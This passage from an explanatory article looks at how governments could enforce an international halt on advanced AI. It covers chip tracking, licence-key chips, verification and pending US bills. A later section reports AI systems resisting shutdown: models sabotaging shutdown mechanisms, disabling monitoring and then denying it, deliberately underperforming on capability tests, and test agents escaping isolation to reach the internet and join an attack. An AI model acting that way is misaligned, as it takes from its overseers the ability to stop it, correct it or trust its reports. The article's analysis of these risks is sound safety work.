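- **Finding the chips.** Training and running the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips. Governments would need to know where these are, and perhaps gather them in data centres they can monitor.
- **Controlling new production.** Otherwise, a country could build a second, unregistered supply.
- **Checking how people use the chips.** Inspectors or monitoring devices would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work.
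- **Securing the models.** Developers would have to protect the files from theft and stop publishing those of dangerous models.

Existing export controls restrict who can buy chips, but not how the owners use them. Perez cites proposals for chips that would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their licence keys. This would make a Halt easier to enforce, but a fault in the renewal system could stop AI services at every company that used the chips, much as one bad file from CrowdStrike stopped computers at thousands of organisations.

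Enforcement would have to last for years. The longer other countries complied, the more a country could gain by secretly restarting its AI systems. Even an order to destroy one model is hard to verify. When the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete models trained on users' faces, the agency relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. Governments in a Halt would need better evidence than a rival's statement that it had complied.

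Parts of this idea now have some support within the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to slow the most advanced automated AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills in Congress. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, describes the bills as a pause on developing systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The pause would last until a federal safety review was in place, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Both bills are in committee. They would bind only the United States, so on their own they would be much less than a Halt.

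### Systems that act against being stopped

The faulty CrowdStrike file didn't spread to other machines, evade detection, or return after administrators deleted it, so each repair left one fewer machine to fix. A capable AI system might be able to start copies of itself on other computers. If it started 30 copies a day while officials shut down 20, the number still running would grow by 10 each day.

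A system that plans far enough ahead has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if it has no fear of death, because almost any task is easier to finish while running. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in experiments that covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take priority over the user's. In a different set of tests, which used realistic and harmless tasks, models misbehaved only about 16 percent of the time in scenarios about resisting shutdown, one of the lowest rates for any motive tested.

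Public reports of AI systems resisting being stopped or corrected are very rare so far. Perez found two possible cases among his 1,213 incidents, and neither looks much like a system trying to preserve itself. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

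The break-in at Hugging Face is more worrying. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents with reduced safeguards. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, set up a message board and reached the open internet, and about 700 joined the attack. Independent investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked, so this wasn't resistance to a shutdown. But OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents, and until someone knows whose system is responsible, nobody can order the right developer to stop it.

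However a model responds to being stopped, people can stop the separate program that carries out its instructions by cancelling the program's passwords or cutting its connection. This works as long as they control the program and know about every copy. If a system obtained its own model files and ran them on someone else's server, that copy would keep running even if the developer switched off everything the developer owned.

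The system could also distort the evidence officials use to decide whether to shut it down. In experiments, models have disabled monitoring and then denied doing so, or deliberately done badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Officials who relied on such tests would use too low a probability in the decision rule and might never order the shutdown. Volkswagen's diesel cars also gave misleading results in emissions tests, but engineers had programmed them to, and investigators could question those engineers.

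Malicious software is a closer parallel than a faulty update. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found a program, later named Triton, that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. But people had written Triton to tamper with those controllers, whereas an AI system might find its own way round a shutdown that its developers had tested and believed would work.

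To avoid the problem, Vincent Conitzer proposes a system whose main goal is its own shutdown. It would do useful work while it was too weak to shut itself down, and would switch itself off once it was capable enough to defeat its containment. Perez points out that this protects people only if developers then stop building stronger systems, and a developer whose best model had just switched itself off would be under great pressure to try again.
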